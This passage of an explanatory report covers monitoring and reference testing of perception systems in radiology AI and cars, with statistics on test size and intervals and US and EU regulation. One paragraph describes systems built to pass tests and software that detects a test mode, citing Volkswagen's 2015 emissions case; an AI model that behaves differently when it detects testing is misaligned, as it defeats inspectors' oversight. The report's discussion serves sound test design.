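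The platform also recorded how often human readers accepted the products' results. Four readers at each trust reviewed 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. At the first trust, experienced radiographers accepted about 72% of results at the start, and this rate didn't change significantly. At the second, where trainee radiologists did the reviews alongside their clinical work, the fitted rate rose from about 70% to 83%. The trainees may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking carefully. The study had no ground truth, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

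The results on inputs and outputs cover only the first trust, because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days and the team tried to collect the second trust's data too late. The study shows that such a platform can run inside hospitals, but the team didn't introduce any known fault, so the results can't show whether the platform would detect one.

### A renamed scan and a new scanner

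*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes real changes that monitoring caught at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. It covers 17 imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. In one case, weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain fell to zero. Staff had changed the description of a type of MRI scan, and the software that sends scans to the algorithm no longer recognised it. Technicians ran the algorithm by hand until the team updated the software's rules.

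A new type of scanner caused the other problem. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often during 2024. Each failure looked different, and the team found the pattern only at its annual review. Many of the failed scans came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which can produce larger images and thinner slices than the algorithm could process. Some jobs ran for over an hour before failing. Specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. The team stopped sending such scans to the algorithm and began developing a new model.

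In both cases, the algorithm produced no output, which a count of outputs could reveal. If the new scanners had produced images of the usual size with slightly different contrast, the algorithm might have kept running and drawn the arteries wrongly. The clinic relies mainly on people, such as the specialists who correct the outlines, to detect wrong outputs. It also gets an alert when a new scanner model appears in the data, which is useful because the alert doesn't depend on the images looking unusual.

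Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) write in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* that radiology AI is commonly unmonitored after installation. They propose running a set of other models on the same scan, so that users can trust a result less when these models don't support it. This can flag doubtful results for individual patients, but a poor image could mislead all the models at once.

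### Fleets of vehicles

A vehicle manufacturer could apply the same charts to cameras. In *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality*, Lee, Schätzle and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for farm machines that classifies whether a camera image is good enough for safe operation. It was right for between 97.6% and 98.9% of 1,592 images, some of them dirty, foggy or overexposed. The monitor classifies one image at a time, but a manufacturer could chart the daily share of each machine's images classified as unsafe.

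A fleet has an advantage over a single hospital because each vehicle can be compared with many others. Fog raises the share of unsafe images for every car in the area, whereas a film on the windscreen affects one car. Comparing each car with others nearby on the same day therefore removes much of the weather's effect. This comparison can't reveal a fault that all the cars share, such as a bad software update or a film that forms in every car of a certain age. To detect such a fault, the manufacturer needs a fixed reference from when the cars were new.

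A large fleet also produces many false alarms. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a chart updated daily raises a false alarm about every 930 days. In a fleet of 10,000 healthy cars, that is about 11 a day. Raising h to 8 reduces this to about one every two days, but increases the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10 days to 16. That seems a good trade for slow faults such as film.

### What unlabelled data can't settle

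After a drift alarm, operators will want to know how accurate the model is now. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this can't be determined from the new images alone. Even someone who knew the exact distribution of the new images, and everything about the old images and their labels, would still need an assumption about what kind of change had happened.

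A simplified example shows why. A model calls a patient ill whenever an X-ray contains a shadow. In the reference period, 200 of every 1,000 X-rays contain one, and later 400 do. Either more patients are ill, or a fault in the detector adds a shadow to some healthy patients' X-rays:

| Per 1,000 X-rays | Shadow, ill | Shadow, healthy | Clear, ill | Clear, healthy | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
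| Reference period | 160 | 40 | 40 | 760 | 92% |
| More patients are ill | 373 | 27 | 93 | 507 | 88% |
| Detector fault | 160 | 240 | 40 | 560 | 72% |

Both explanations produce 400 X-rays with a shadow and 600 without, so the drift monitor can't show whether the model is nearly as good as before or wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Real images contain more detail, and a false shadow may look different from a real one. But estimating accuracy from that difference requires assuming what real disease looks like on the new images, which is uncertain.

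Garg and colleagues prove this for two common assumptions. Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes but the chance of disease for a given image stays the same. Under label shift, the share of ill patients changes but the images of ill people look the same as before. In their example, both assumptions fit the same data but lead to different error rates for every classifier, so a method that estimates the error rate correctly under one assumption will get it wrong under the other. The correction for mammography scores in Roschewitz and colleagues' study also depends on such an assumption.

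Estimates can still be useful when the assumption is reasonable. Garg and colleagues propose estimating a model's error rate from its confidence. If the model gets 10% of the labelled reference cases wrong, the software finds the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below. If 25% of new cases fall below the same level, it estimates an error rate of 25%. In tests on many kinds of shift, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But it works only if low-confidence cases become more common in step with errors, and Ferdous's test with dark food photographs showed that a hospital can't assume this.

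### Getting labels after all

The alternative is to obtain some correct answers. Many become available without extra testing, but late. A hospital could check after a year which patients with a "normal" X-ray have since been diagnosed with cancer. This gives the best evidence about misses, but it reflects how the model and scanner performed a year ago and omits patients who went elsewhere for care.

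Radiologists' reports are available much sooner. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) notes that radiologists often resist requests to verify each AI result on the spot, and hospitals use the final report as a substitute for ground truth. Software then has to turn free text into labels. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, a program searched emergency X-ray reports for terms such as "rib fracture" and phrases such as "no evidence of", and the researchers checked 200 of the reports by hand. Language models can handle more varied wording. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 agreed with experts on 95% to 98% of cancer findings in CT reports, but warns that the remaining errors distort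 the measured accuracy of the AI being evaluated.

The distortion can be large when a disease is rare. Suppose an AI has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the labeling software is right 97% of the time. If 20 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software labels about 19 of them correctly but also labels about 29 healthy patients as ill. The AI correctly classifies nearly all of those 29 as healthy, but the hospital counts each of these results as a miss, so it measures a sensitivity of 39% instead of 90%. If 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, the measured sensitivity is 71%. A fall in the number of ill patients would therefore look like a sharp decline in the AI's sensitivity, even though the AI hadn't changed.

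Reports are also a weaker check if the radiologist saw the AI's result first. The trainees in the FAMOS study accepted more of the AI's results as the weeks passed. If readers start to follow the AI, their reports keep agreeing with it even when it gets worse. Reports written before the radiologist sees the AI's result avoid this problem.

In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider letting AI report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, which UK rules don't currently allow. Hospitals would then lose discrepancy audits, which depend on a radiologist's reading. Nash and colleagues doubt that reports of harm could replace these audits, because staff rarely report incidents with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has called normal.

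The selection has to be random, because a sample of complaints or odd-looking images would leave out misses that nobody suspects. It also has to be fairly large. If one in 100 of the "normal" X-rays is wrong, an audit of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one error, and an audit of 300 has a 95% chance. These figures assume the radiologist recognises every error, so the real chances are lower.

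Drift monitoring can make audits more efficient. Suppose one of a hospital's ten scanners develops a fault and the AI wrongly passes 5% of its X-rays. A random audit of 300 X-rays would include about 30 from that scanner, with one or two errors. If a drift alarm has singled out the scanner, the hospital can audit 300 X-rays from it and expect about 15 errors. The alarm only has to identify the scanner, because the radiologists measure the AI's accuracy during the audit.

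Some hospitals may prefer an automatic response. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes one for a platform that runs imaging models. A breach of the monitoring limits triggers a new validation while the model runs silently in the background. If this doesn't resolve the problem, the platform returns to an earlier version of the model. That would help after a bad model update, but the earlier version may read images from a changed scanner just as badly.

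When a hospital knows that its equipment will change, it can remove much of the ambiguity. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* recommends processing some tissue slides on both the old and the new system and comparing the AI's results. Because the tissue is the same, a different mix of patients can't explain a difference in the results. A pathologist may still have to decide which result is right. Radiology departments can't easily use this method, because a second X-ray or CT scan would expose the patient to more radiation.

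## Tests with a known answer, and how often to run them

A reference test presents an input whose correct answer the tester already knows. For an X-ray machine, that input can be a phantom, a block of plastic and wax whose manufacturer knows exactly what is inside. A technician X-rays the phantom and compares the picture with its known contents. Unlike a patient, a phantom can go through the machine as often as the hospital likes.

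A reference test doesn't rely on the system to report its own faults. If a car should find ten targets and finds seven, it has missed three, however confident it was and whether or not a fault code appeared. Unlike drift monitoring, which shows only whether the output has changed, the test shows whether the output is right. But it covers only the moment of the test and the parts of the system that the target's signal passes through.

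### The phantom test in mammography

The American College of Radiology's *Digital Mammography Quality Control Manual* (2018) tells clinics to image a phantom every week, after relevant repairs, and when they install new equipment. The phantom imitates a breast that is half glandular tissue and half fat, compressed to 4.2 centimetres. Its wax insert contains fibres, groups of tiny specks and round lumps called masses, each in six sizes.

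The technician opens an examination as if for a patient, places the phantom in the same position as every week and lowers the paddle with the same force. The X-ray settings are those the clinic would use for a real breast of this kind. The technician then dims the lights, checks the picture for streaks, blotches and dead pixels, and counts the visible objects from the largest down:

| Object | What earns a full point | Points needed, out of 6 | Smallest size needed to pass |
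|---|---|---|---|
| Fibres, 10 mm long | At least 8 mm visible | 2 | 0.75 mm thick |
| Groups of six specks | At least 4 specks visible | 3 | 0.23 mm across |
| Masses | At least three-quarters of a round border visible | 2 | 0.75 mm thick |

A partly visible object earns half a point and ends the count for its type. The American College of Radiology's *Phantom Testing* gives the sizes and also covers an older, smaller phantom, which requires four fibres instead of two only because its series starts with thicker ones. The thinnest fibre needed is 0.75 millimetres in both, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which phantom was used.

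If the phantom test fails, the technician checks the settings and repeats it. After a second failure, the clinic must correct the fault before it examines another patient. US regulations (eCFR) also require clinics to stop examinations after some kinds of failure, but allow 30 days to correct others.

According to the manual, a weekly test is worthwhile because radiologists may notice an abrupt change in the machine's pictures during routine work, but finding a gradual one takes regular testing. The pass mark is coarse, however, so a machine that shows five fibres in January and three in June passes every week. A clinic would notice this decline only if it recorded the scores and compared them over time.

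The test also relies on a person looking at a screen, so it doesn't check how an AI model handles images from the same machine. A sharpening update like the one Roschewitz and colleagues simulated could make the specks in a phantom easier to see while making the AI less reliable.

### Charts for cameras

The closest equivalent for a camera is a printed chart. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* describes an ISO method that measures how much contrast remains as a pattern gets finer, which is essentially the modulation transfer function. Contrast here is the difference between the brightest and darkest values divided by their sum. If a healthy camera records a chart's fine bars at brightness 200 and 50, the contrast is 0.6. If a hazed camera records the same bars at 150 and 100, the contrast is 0.2, a loss of two-thirds.

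Another method, from the standards body ASTM International, was designed for robots and resembles an optician's test. The score is the smallest target, such as a QR code, that the robot can read correctly. The method tests the camera and some recognition software, but not the software that recognises pedestrians. The Virginia Tech report found no consistent method across the car industry for measuring image quality.

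A nearby chart can match the apparent size of a distant object. A 13-centimetre figure at 3 metres fills about the same angle as a person 1.7 metres tall at 40 metres. But a car's camera may focus less sharply at 3 metres, and that distance is too short to test how well the camera sees through fog.

### Targets for sensor calibration

Workshops already use known targets to aim sensors. According to repair guidance that the Virginia Tech report cites, the technician first finds the line along which the rear wheels push the car, then places the target at a precise position relative to that line, typically 3 to 6 metres from the car. Camera targets have black and white patterns, and radar targets have metal parts that reflect the signal. A diagnostic tool starts the aiming process and indicates when it is complete. Some sensors also need a drive of 5 to 30 minutes on fairly straight roads with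 clear lane markings.

The target has to be in the right place. If it stands 4 metres away and 1 centimetre too far to the left, the error grows to 10 centimetres at 40 metres. A careless workshop can therefore misaim a camera that was correctly aimed when the car arrived.

This procedure is more a repair than a test. It is meant to leave the sensor correctly aimed, and the result doesn't show how far off the sensor was before. If a workshop recorded that error first, it could tell how long the car had probably been at risk and whether similar cars need checking. The preparation can also remove evidence, because technicians inflate the tyres, empty the boot and clean the windscreen in front of the camera. Any dirt blocking the camera's view may therefore be gone before anyone tests it.

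### Simulated radar echoes

A radar target simulator makes a car's radar detect objects that aren't there by receiving its signal, changing it and sending it back. The delay sets the apparent distance. A signal takes about 267 nanoseconds to travel to an object 40 metres away and back. A small change in frequency sets the apparent speed. At 76.5 GHz, an object approaching at 10 metres per second raises the frequency by about 5,100 hertz. The strength of the returned signal sets the apparent size.

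The German inspection company DEKRA has built a demonstrator on this principle. It imitates vehicles and people in front of a stationary car while a test engineer uses the car's diagnostic port to read what the system has detected (Vogel, 2024, *Driver Assistance Systems*). If the demonstrator presents a pedestrian at 30 metres and the car reports one at 35, the engineer knows the error is 5 metres. The data also show what action the car would take, such as emergency braking.

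Many driver assistance functions only work when the car is moving, so the car needs a test mode. Carmakers would also have to provide the measurements in a standard form. DEKRA chose radar because it was the most common type of sensor, but expects a similar approach to work for cameras and lidars.

A strong, clear echo is an easy test, however. The Virginia Tech radar that lost about 12 decibels behind filler and mesh would probably pass a test with a large simulated lorry. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a loss of 12 decibels roughly halves the range at which the radar can detect a weak target:

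range after loss = range before × 10^(−12/40) ≈ 0.5 × range before

To reveal this, the simulator would have to gradually weaken its echoes until the radar stopped detecting them, as a hearing test uses quieter and quieter tones. The echo strength at which detection stops would show the loss directly.

Larger installations test the whole car. dSPACE, a maker of simulation equipment, describes one in which the car drives and steers on rollers while a monitor shows its camera a virtual road and a simulator sends matching echoes to its radar. Rohde & Schwarz (2024) describes a similar project with the machinery maker Dürr. Such a test can cover everything from the sensors to the brakes. dSPACE and Rohde & Schwarz both sell the equipment, so somebody independent would have to measure how well it distinguishes degraded cars from healthy ones. Real glare is hard to reproduce because a monitor can't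 match the brightness of the sun.

### Replaying stored pictures

The cheapest reference test needs no target. A carmaker or hospital stores a set of pictures with known answers and runs them through the model at intervals. If neither the software nor the hardware has changed, the output should be the same as last time, apart from tiny rounding differences on some processors. Even one clear difference then shows that something is wrong, such as a damaged file or a changed threshold.

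A model update is supposed to change the output, so the tester has to compare the new output with the correct answers. The test pictures also can't come from the training data, because the model may do well on pictures it has already learned.

A replay can't reveal a problem with the lens, because the stored pictures never pass through it, so a car with a covered camera could still pass the test. What else the replay misses depends on what is stored. If a hospital stores finished mammograms, a software update on the scanner won't affect them, and the replay will miss the kind of change that disrupted Roschewitz and colleagues' model. If the hospital keeps the detector's raw readings and runs them through the new software first, the replay can reveal the change.

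The tests therefore cover different parts of the chain:

| Test | Lens, antenna or detector | Signal processing | Perception model | Braking decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom scored by a person | Yes | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Camera chart | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Sensor calibration target | Yes | Yes | Aiming software only | No |
| Radar simulator with diagnostic data | Yes | Yes | Yes, for radar | Possibly |
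| Virtual road with monitor and radar simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replay of raw readings | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Replay of finished pictures | No | No | Yes | Possibly |

A car can pass both the chart test and the replay test and still fail on the road. The chart may show a slight loss of contrast that is within the allowed limit, while the replay uses only perfect pictures, so neither test shows how the model performs with that slight loss. That requires a test of the complete car, like the one in which Virginia Tech's Vehicle 1 failed to brake.

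### How many targets

Even a healthy system misses some targets, and a degraded one still finds most of them. Suppose a healthy system detects 98% of targets and a degraded one detects 90%. In a test with ten targets, the degraded system has a 35% chance of finding them all.

If the test allows no misses, it takes 29 targets to catch about 95% of degraded systems, because 0.9^29 is 4.7%. But 0.98^29 is only 56%, so the same test fails 44% of healthy systems. In general, the chance of passing is

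P(pass) = Σ C(n, j) × m^j × (1 − m)^(n − j), for j from 0 to c

Here n is the number of targets, m is the chance of missing each one, c is the number of misses allowed, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j targets the system misses. Allowing misses makes the test kinder to healthy systems, and adding targets restores its ability to catch degraded ones:

| Targets | Misses allowed | Degraded systems caught | Healthy systems failed |
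|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 95% | 44% |
| 29 | 1 | 80% | 11% |
| 46 | 1 | 95% | 23% |
| 61 | 2 | 95% | 12% |
| 76 | 3 | 95% | 7% |
| 89 | 4 | 95% | 3% |

In a fleet of 10,000 cars with 100 degraded ones, the strict 29-target test catches 95 of the degraded cars but fails about 4,390 healthy ones. The 89-target test also catches 95 and fails about 330 healthy cars.

Repeating a failed test, as mammography technicians do, can be less effective than running a single longer test. If a car has to fail the strict 29-target test twice, the share of healthy cars that fail drops to 20%, but the share of degraded cars caught also drops, to 91%. A single test with 61 targets and two misses allowed does better on both measures. A repeat is still useful for finding mistakes in the set-up, such as a badly placed target.

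Detecting smaller differences takes far more targets. A tester needs nearly 800 to distinguish a system that detects 98% of targets from one that detects 96%, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction. To be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than one target in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 targets without a miss. A radar simulator might be able to present that many, but driving a customer's car at a dummy 3,000 times is impractical.

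These figures assume that misses are independent. Eighty-nine pictures of one dummy from the same spot are closer to one independent test than to 89, because a system that misses the first will probably miss the rest. So the targets have to vary in distance, position, size and contrast.

Measuring a quantity can take far fewer trials than counting hits and misses. Suppose haze lowers a camera's contrast on a chart by 10 points, and repeated measurements on the same camera vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the tester averages three measurements and fails any camera more than 5 points below normal, the test wrongly fails about 4% of clear cameras and passes about 4% of hazy ones. Three photographs are then enough, where counting hits and misses would take 89 targets. But this test measures only contrast, so somebody still has to find out how much contrast the model needs.

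### How often to test

Between tests, a degraded system stays in use. If the interval between tests is T and each test has sensitivity s, the average time a fault goes undetected is

T/2 + T(1 − s)/s

The first part is the average wait for the next test, if the fault is equally likely to begin at any time in the interval. The second part is the average delay from missed detections. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − s, so the average number of misses before the first detection is (1 − s)/s, and each miss adds another interval. For a yearly test with a sensitivity of 0.8, the total is 6 + 12 × 0.25 = 9 months.

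| Interval | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10.5 days | 5.3 days | 3.9 days |
| 6 months | 9 months | 4.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 1 year | 18 months | 9 months | 6.6 months |
| 2 years | 36 months | 18 months | 13.3 months |

By this measure, a test that catches half of the faults and is run every six months is as good as a yearly test that catches 80%. A quick, cheap check can therefore be as good as a thorough one if people run it often enough.

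Safety engineers use a simpler version for the proof tests that Rausand describes. If a dangerous fault that the equipment doesn't detect itself occurs at rate λ, the average probability that the system is in a failed state is approximately

λ × T/2

If faults occur at rate λ and a test is run every T, the probability that a fault is present grows from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next, with an average of about λT/2. This assumes that λT is small, the test finds every fault, and repair is immediate. With one fault every two years and a yearly test, the formula gives an average of 25%, while the exact figure is 21%.

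For an imperfect test, the full undetected time replaces T/2. Suppose 2% of cars a year develop a film thick enough to harm the camera. With a perfect yearly test, about 1% of cars are degraded at any moment. If the test's sensitivity is 0.8, the undetected time averages 0.75 years, so the share is 0.02 × 0.75 = 1.5%, or 150 cars in a fleet of 10,000.

### Choosing the interval

More frequent tests cost more money and produce more false failures. If a test costs C, including the average cost of false failures, and a year of undetected degradation costs h, the cheapest interval is

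T = √(C / (λh(1/s − 1/2)))

Because of the square root, a fault that is four times as common justifies testing twice as often, not four times as often.

Suppose λ is 2% a year, h is €4,000, each false failure costs €150 for a needless workshop visit, and the strict 29-target test costs €20 and the 89-target test €30. Including false failures, the 29-target test costs about €87 and is best run every 17 months, while the 89-target test costs €35 and is best run every 11 months. Using the 89-target test lowers the total yearly cost of testing and undetected faults from about €124 per car to €79. h is hard to estimate because it depends on how many crashes the degradation causes.

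Ordinary vehicle inspections provide some evidence on intervals, although it concerns defects in general and not sensors. CITA, an international association for vehicle inspection, reported in September 2026 on a study of 11,604 passenger cars in which defects became much more common with age. In the researchers' model for Germany, inspecting cars yearly instead of every two years from the age of ten reduced injury accidents in 2035 by 1.4% to 6.3%, depending on how the country's cars change. The estimated benefits for 2024 to 2035 were €22.6 billion and the estimated costs were €12.2 billion. These results come from a model, and CITA has an interest in inspections, but the formula would also give a shorter interval for older cars if λ rises with age.

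The study also found considerably more defects in cars before their owners prepared them for inspection than in cars arriving at the test. Many owners evidently look for faults when an inspection is due, so they find a worn tyre sooner, but this probably does little to help them find a film behind a plastic cover.

Some faults begin on a known day. Replacing a windscreen or repairing a bumper can cause one, and a test before the car leaves the workshop can reveal it without waiting for the next scheduled test. US mammography rules already require tests after certain repairs, and they require clinics with mobile X-ray units to check image quality at every new location before the first examination. For film-based clinics that don't operate every week, the US Food and Drug Administration's *MQSA Alternative Standard #3* requires a phantom test in each week in which they examine patients.

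### Faults that a test can't detect

The formula for undetected time also assumes that misses are independent, so that a fault missed this year has the same chance of detection next year. This is reasonable if the test missed the fault by chance, for example because the targets happened to be easy, but not if the test can't detect that kind of fault at all. For example, a test that measures only sharpness will miss a misaimed camera every year.

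Take the fleet of 10,000 cars again, with 200 new faults a year. In one case, every fault has an 80% chance of detection at each test. In the other, the test always detects 80% of faults and never detects the rest. If owners keep the cars for ten years and nothing else reveals the faults, these are the approximate numbers of degraded cars at the end:

| | Yearly test | Monthly test |
|---|---|---|
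| Each fault has an 80% chance of detection | 150 | 13 |
| 80% of faults always detected, 20% never | 480 | 407 |

In the second case, 400 of the cars have faults that the test can't find. Running it twelve times as often wouldn't reveal them, but a different kind of test might.

Retesting the cars whose faults were missed would distinguish the two cases, which a single round of testing can't do because the test catches 80% of the faults in both. The second test would find about 80% of the missed faults if misses are independent, and none if the test can't detect those faults. To know which cars to retest, researchers need a group of cars whose faults they already know about, for example because they introduced the faults themselves.

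### The test hall and the road

A test hall is dry, evenly lit and free of traffic, so a test there can miss faults that appear on the road. A film on the windscreen that scatters low sun may barely affect the camera's image of a chart under ceiling lamps, so the test needs a bright light near the edge of the camera's view, at roughly the angle of a setting sun. Rain and fog are harder to reproduce, and a brief test may end before a radar heats up or moisture collects on a lens.

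Intermittent faults are harder to detect. Suppose a loose connector affects a camera 10% of the time. Even a perfect test detects the fault only if it is active during the test, so the sensitivity is at most 0.1. With a yearly test, the average undetected time is then 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 years, which is most of a car's life. An onboard monitor that records brief faults is far more likely to catch it, and an inspector could read the monitor's records during the test.

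Carmakers can also design a system to do well in the test. If every inspection uses the same dummy at the same distance, engineers will make sure their software recognises that dummy. Even without any dishonesty, a pass would then be weak evidence that the system recognises real pedestrians. A test mode like the one DEKRA needs creates a further risk because it lets the software detect that a test is under way. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Inspectors can make it harder to design for the test by choosing distances, speeds and targets at random and by keeping some of the targets secret.

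Unrealistic targets can make a healthy system fail a test or a degraded one pass. A healthy model may not recognise a computer-drawn pedestrian on a monitor, because it learned from real ones. A system with a degraded camera may still detect a high-contrast dummy but miss someone in a dark coat at dusk. A test could use a series of targets with decreasing contrast, like the fibres in the phantom. Missing the faintest target that a healthy system can detect would then be an early sign of degradation.

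Setting the pass mark then requires measurements on damaged cars. DEKRA planned such a project with FSD, the organisation that draws up Germany's inspection specifications. According to Vogel, the partners intended to misalign sensors and imitate parking bumps, stone chips and bad repairs to find out how much damage affects safety. The same cars could be used to measure a test's sensitivity, but a precise estimate requires many of them. If a test catches 40 of 50 degraded cars, its sensitivity is probably between 67% and 89%. For a yearly test, the average undetected time would be about 12 months at the lower figure and about 7 at the higher.

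## Vision tests, inspections and medical-device rules

Tests for undetected degradation do little good unless someone is required to run them. Rules can require testing before a perception system goes into use, periodically afterwards, or continuously while it runs. Professional drivers must pass an eye test before they start work and periodically afterwards, and several proposals for cars copy this.

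### The eyesight rule for commercial drivers

In the United States, the rules for people who drive lorries and buses across state lines are in eCFR's *Qualifications of Drivers and Longer Combination Vehicle (LCV) Driver Instructors*. Section 391.41 sets the eyesight standard:

| Requirement | Closest counterpart in a camera |
|---|---|
| Acuity of at least 20/40 in each eye and in both together, with or without glasses | Sharpness |
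| A horizontal field of vision of at least 70 degrees in each eye | An unblocked view |
| The ability to recognise red, green and amber traffic signals | Correct colours |

An acuity of 20/40 means a driver can read at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can read at 40. At 40 metres, that driver can read letters with strokes about 2.3 centimetres wide. Under section 391.45, drivers need a new medical examination at least every 24 months, or sooner if an injury or illness impairs their ability to do the job.

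FMCSA's *Qualifications of Drivers Vision Standard* (2022), a rule from the federal agency that regulates lorry and bus companies, gave drivers whose worse eye fails the vision standard another way to qualify. Under eCFR's *Physical qualification standards for an individual*, the better eye must meet the standard, the vision loss must be stable, and the driver must have an examination every year. The employer must also generally give the driver a road test first. For a car with one weak camera, the same approach would mean more frequent checks and a test of whether the whole car still brakes for a pedestrian.

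A camera test based on the human vision rule could share its weaknesses. Eye charts usually have black letters on a white background, so someone with a cloudy lens may read them well and still struggle in low sun. A hazed camera could pass a similar test. Experts agreed on an early version of the rule's limits in the late 1930s, but researchers later had trouble finding firm evidence for the exact figures.

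An examiner giving an eye test can assume that someone who sees a cyclist clearly will recognise one. A perception model can miss the cyclist even when the image is sharp, so a vision test for cars has to cover recognition as well as the sensor.

### A Swiss test track

*Vision test for autonomous cars*, from the Swiss federal research institute Empa, describes an attempt to develop a test of how well self-driving cars see. Miriam Elser, who led the project, compared it with the repeat eye tests that professional drivers take. She wanted people to still be able to trust a self-driving car after several years and thousands of miles. According to Empa, only about 20 of more than 1,000 research papers on autonomous driving in the previous five years dealt with the quality of sensor data.

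Her team drove a Lexus fitted with a camera, a lidar and a radar round a 180-metre track behind the institute. On every lap, the camera passed the same lane markings, the lidar scanned the same row of windows, and the radar measured the distance to the same five metal bins. Because the scene stayed the same, a change in the data had to come from the sensors or the conditions. The Swiss metrology institute, METAS, examined the same sensors in a laboratory, where it is easier to change one condition at a time.

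The Swiss roads office, which helped pay for the work, wanted to be able to assess automated cars regularly and independently of their makers. It also wanted investigators to be able to "interview" a car after a crash. Sensors produce far too much raw data to store it all, so Empa expects the law will have to specify what a car must keep. Even a few seconds of images and the input monitor's health score would help distinguish a hazed camera from a software error.

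Empa's *Autonomous Mobility* gives the project's goal as developing test methods that detect whether sensors have become "blind" with age or because of a defect. The project published a 151-page report in July 2021, but it was research and didn't oblige anyone to test cars. Its test car was easier to examine than an ordinary one because the researchers had fitted it with their own sensors and driving computer. Empa calls the data processing in manufacturers' cars a black box. An inspector repeating the laps with a customer's car would need access to its measurements or would have to judge the car by its behavior.

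### Wipers for cars without drivers

US federal standards 103 and 104 require cars to have equipment that defrosts, wipes and washes the windscreen. In March 2026, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* proposed exempting cars that have an automated driving system (ADS) and no steering wheel or pedals. An ADS does all of the driving, unlike a driver-assistance system (ADAS). NHTSA reasons that the standards exist to give a human driver a clear view, so they serve no safety purpose in a car that no human can drive. Cars with manual controls would still have to comply, even if they also had an ADS.

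The agency has a point, because these standards were not written to protect sensors. Standard 104 divides the windscreen into areas by their angle from the driver's eyes. It has no area for a camera behind the mirror and doesn't mention a lidar on the roof.

*CR comments to NHTSA on the notice of proposed rulemaking*, published by the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports in April 2026, accepts this reasoning but objects that NHTSA's proposal has no new requirements to replace the old ones. Consumer Reports argues that removing the driver shifts the visibility problem to the car's sensors, which also have to cope with fog, snow, frost and dirt. It asks for specific federal performance standards for perception and supports the idea of a "vision test".

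NHTSA responds that manufacturers remain responsible for safety. Failing to monitor the sensors and clear obstructions "could constitute a vehicle safety defect", which could lead to a recall. But the agency usually has to prove a defect after cars are on the road, whereas a standard would set the requirement before any were sold. The agency's investigation of Tesla, for example, had produced no final finding after two years.

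According to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA proposed in June 2026 to drop the brake pedal requirement for driverless cars but keep the required stopping distances. Those distances can still be tested because they don't depend on who is driving. The wiper rule, however, describes clean glass from the position of a human eye, so it leaves nothing to measure when there is no driver. Consumer Reports is in effect asking NHTSA for a measurable performance requirement for perception, like the stopping distance for brakes.

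The same notice contains a possible model for a sensor test. The notice would update the test for windscreen washers, in which a tester applies a mixture of 92.5% tap water, 5% saturated salt water and 2.5% coarse dust to the windscreen and lets it dry completely. The washers and wipers then have to clear set areas of the glass within five wiper cycles. A sensor test could use the same mixture but require the car to detect a pedestrian dummy at a set distance after cleaning itself, which would test cleaning and perception together. This test wouldn't reveal film on the inside of the glass, which wipers don't reach.

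### Public support and the state of the rule

Consumer Reports also cites its December 2024 survey of 2,130 US adults, in which 59% strongly supported a federal vision test for autonomous vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported it. The sample was nationally representative, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, so broad support seems real. But the survey described a test that would ensure these vehicles detect people and objects as well as a human driver would. Few people would oppose that if nobody mentioned the cost, and the answers can't show whether such a test is feasible. The survey also came 15 months before NHTSA's proposal, so it doesn't measure opinion on the wiper exemption.

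The organisation doesn't specify the test's targets, distances or weather conditions. It also doesn't propose repeating the test as cars age. Federal safety standards apply to new vehicles, and US manufacturers certify their own compliance. A vision test done only on new vehicles could show that a design works in fog, but it would come too early to detect a film that forms in the first year.

The exemption doesn't seem to be final. In mid-2026, Overdrive's *DOT clearing way for driverless trucks with wiper, mirror, steering exemptions* quoted an NHTSA list that still included it among the proposed updates. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a round-up from 19 November, mentions no final rule.

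A broader test may follow from NHTSA. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, spoke in July 2026 of plans for "behavioral competencies" that autonomous vehicles would have to demonstrate in tests. The agency wants to finish them before President Trump's term ends. The recent incidents in the article involved construction zones, school buses and emergency scenes, so it isn't clear that the competencies will include driving in poor visibility. Meanwhile, NHTSA has withdrawn its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles.

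### The European inspection revision

European countries already test used cars at fixed intervals, and a perception check could be added to those tests. On 24 April 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the rules for periodic technical inspection. The revision would add 62 electronic systems, including automatic emergency braking, lane keeping and automated driving, to the test as a new item 10.

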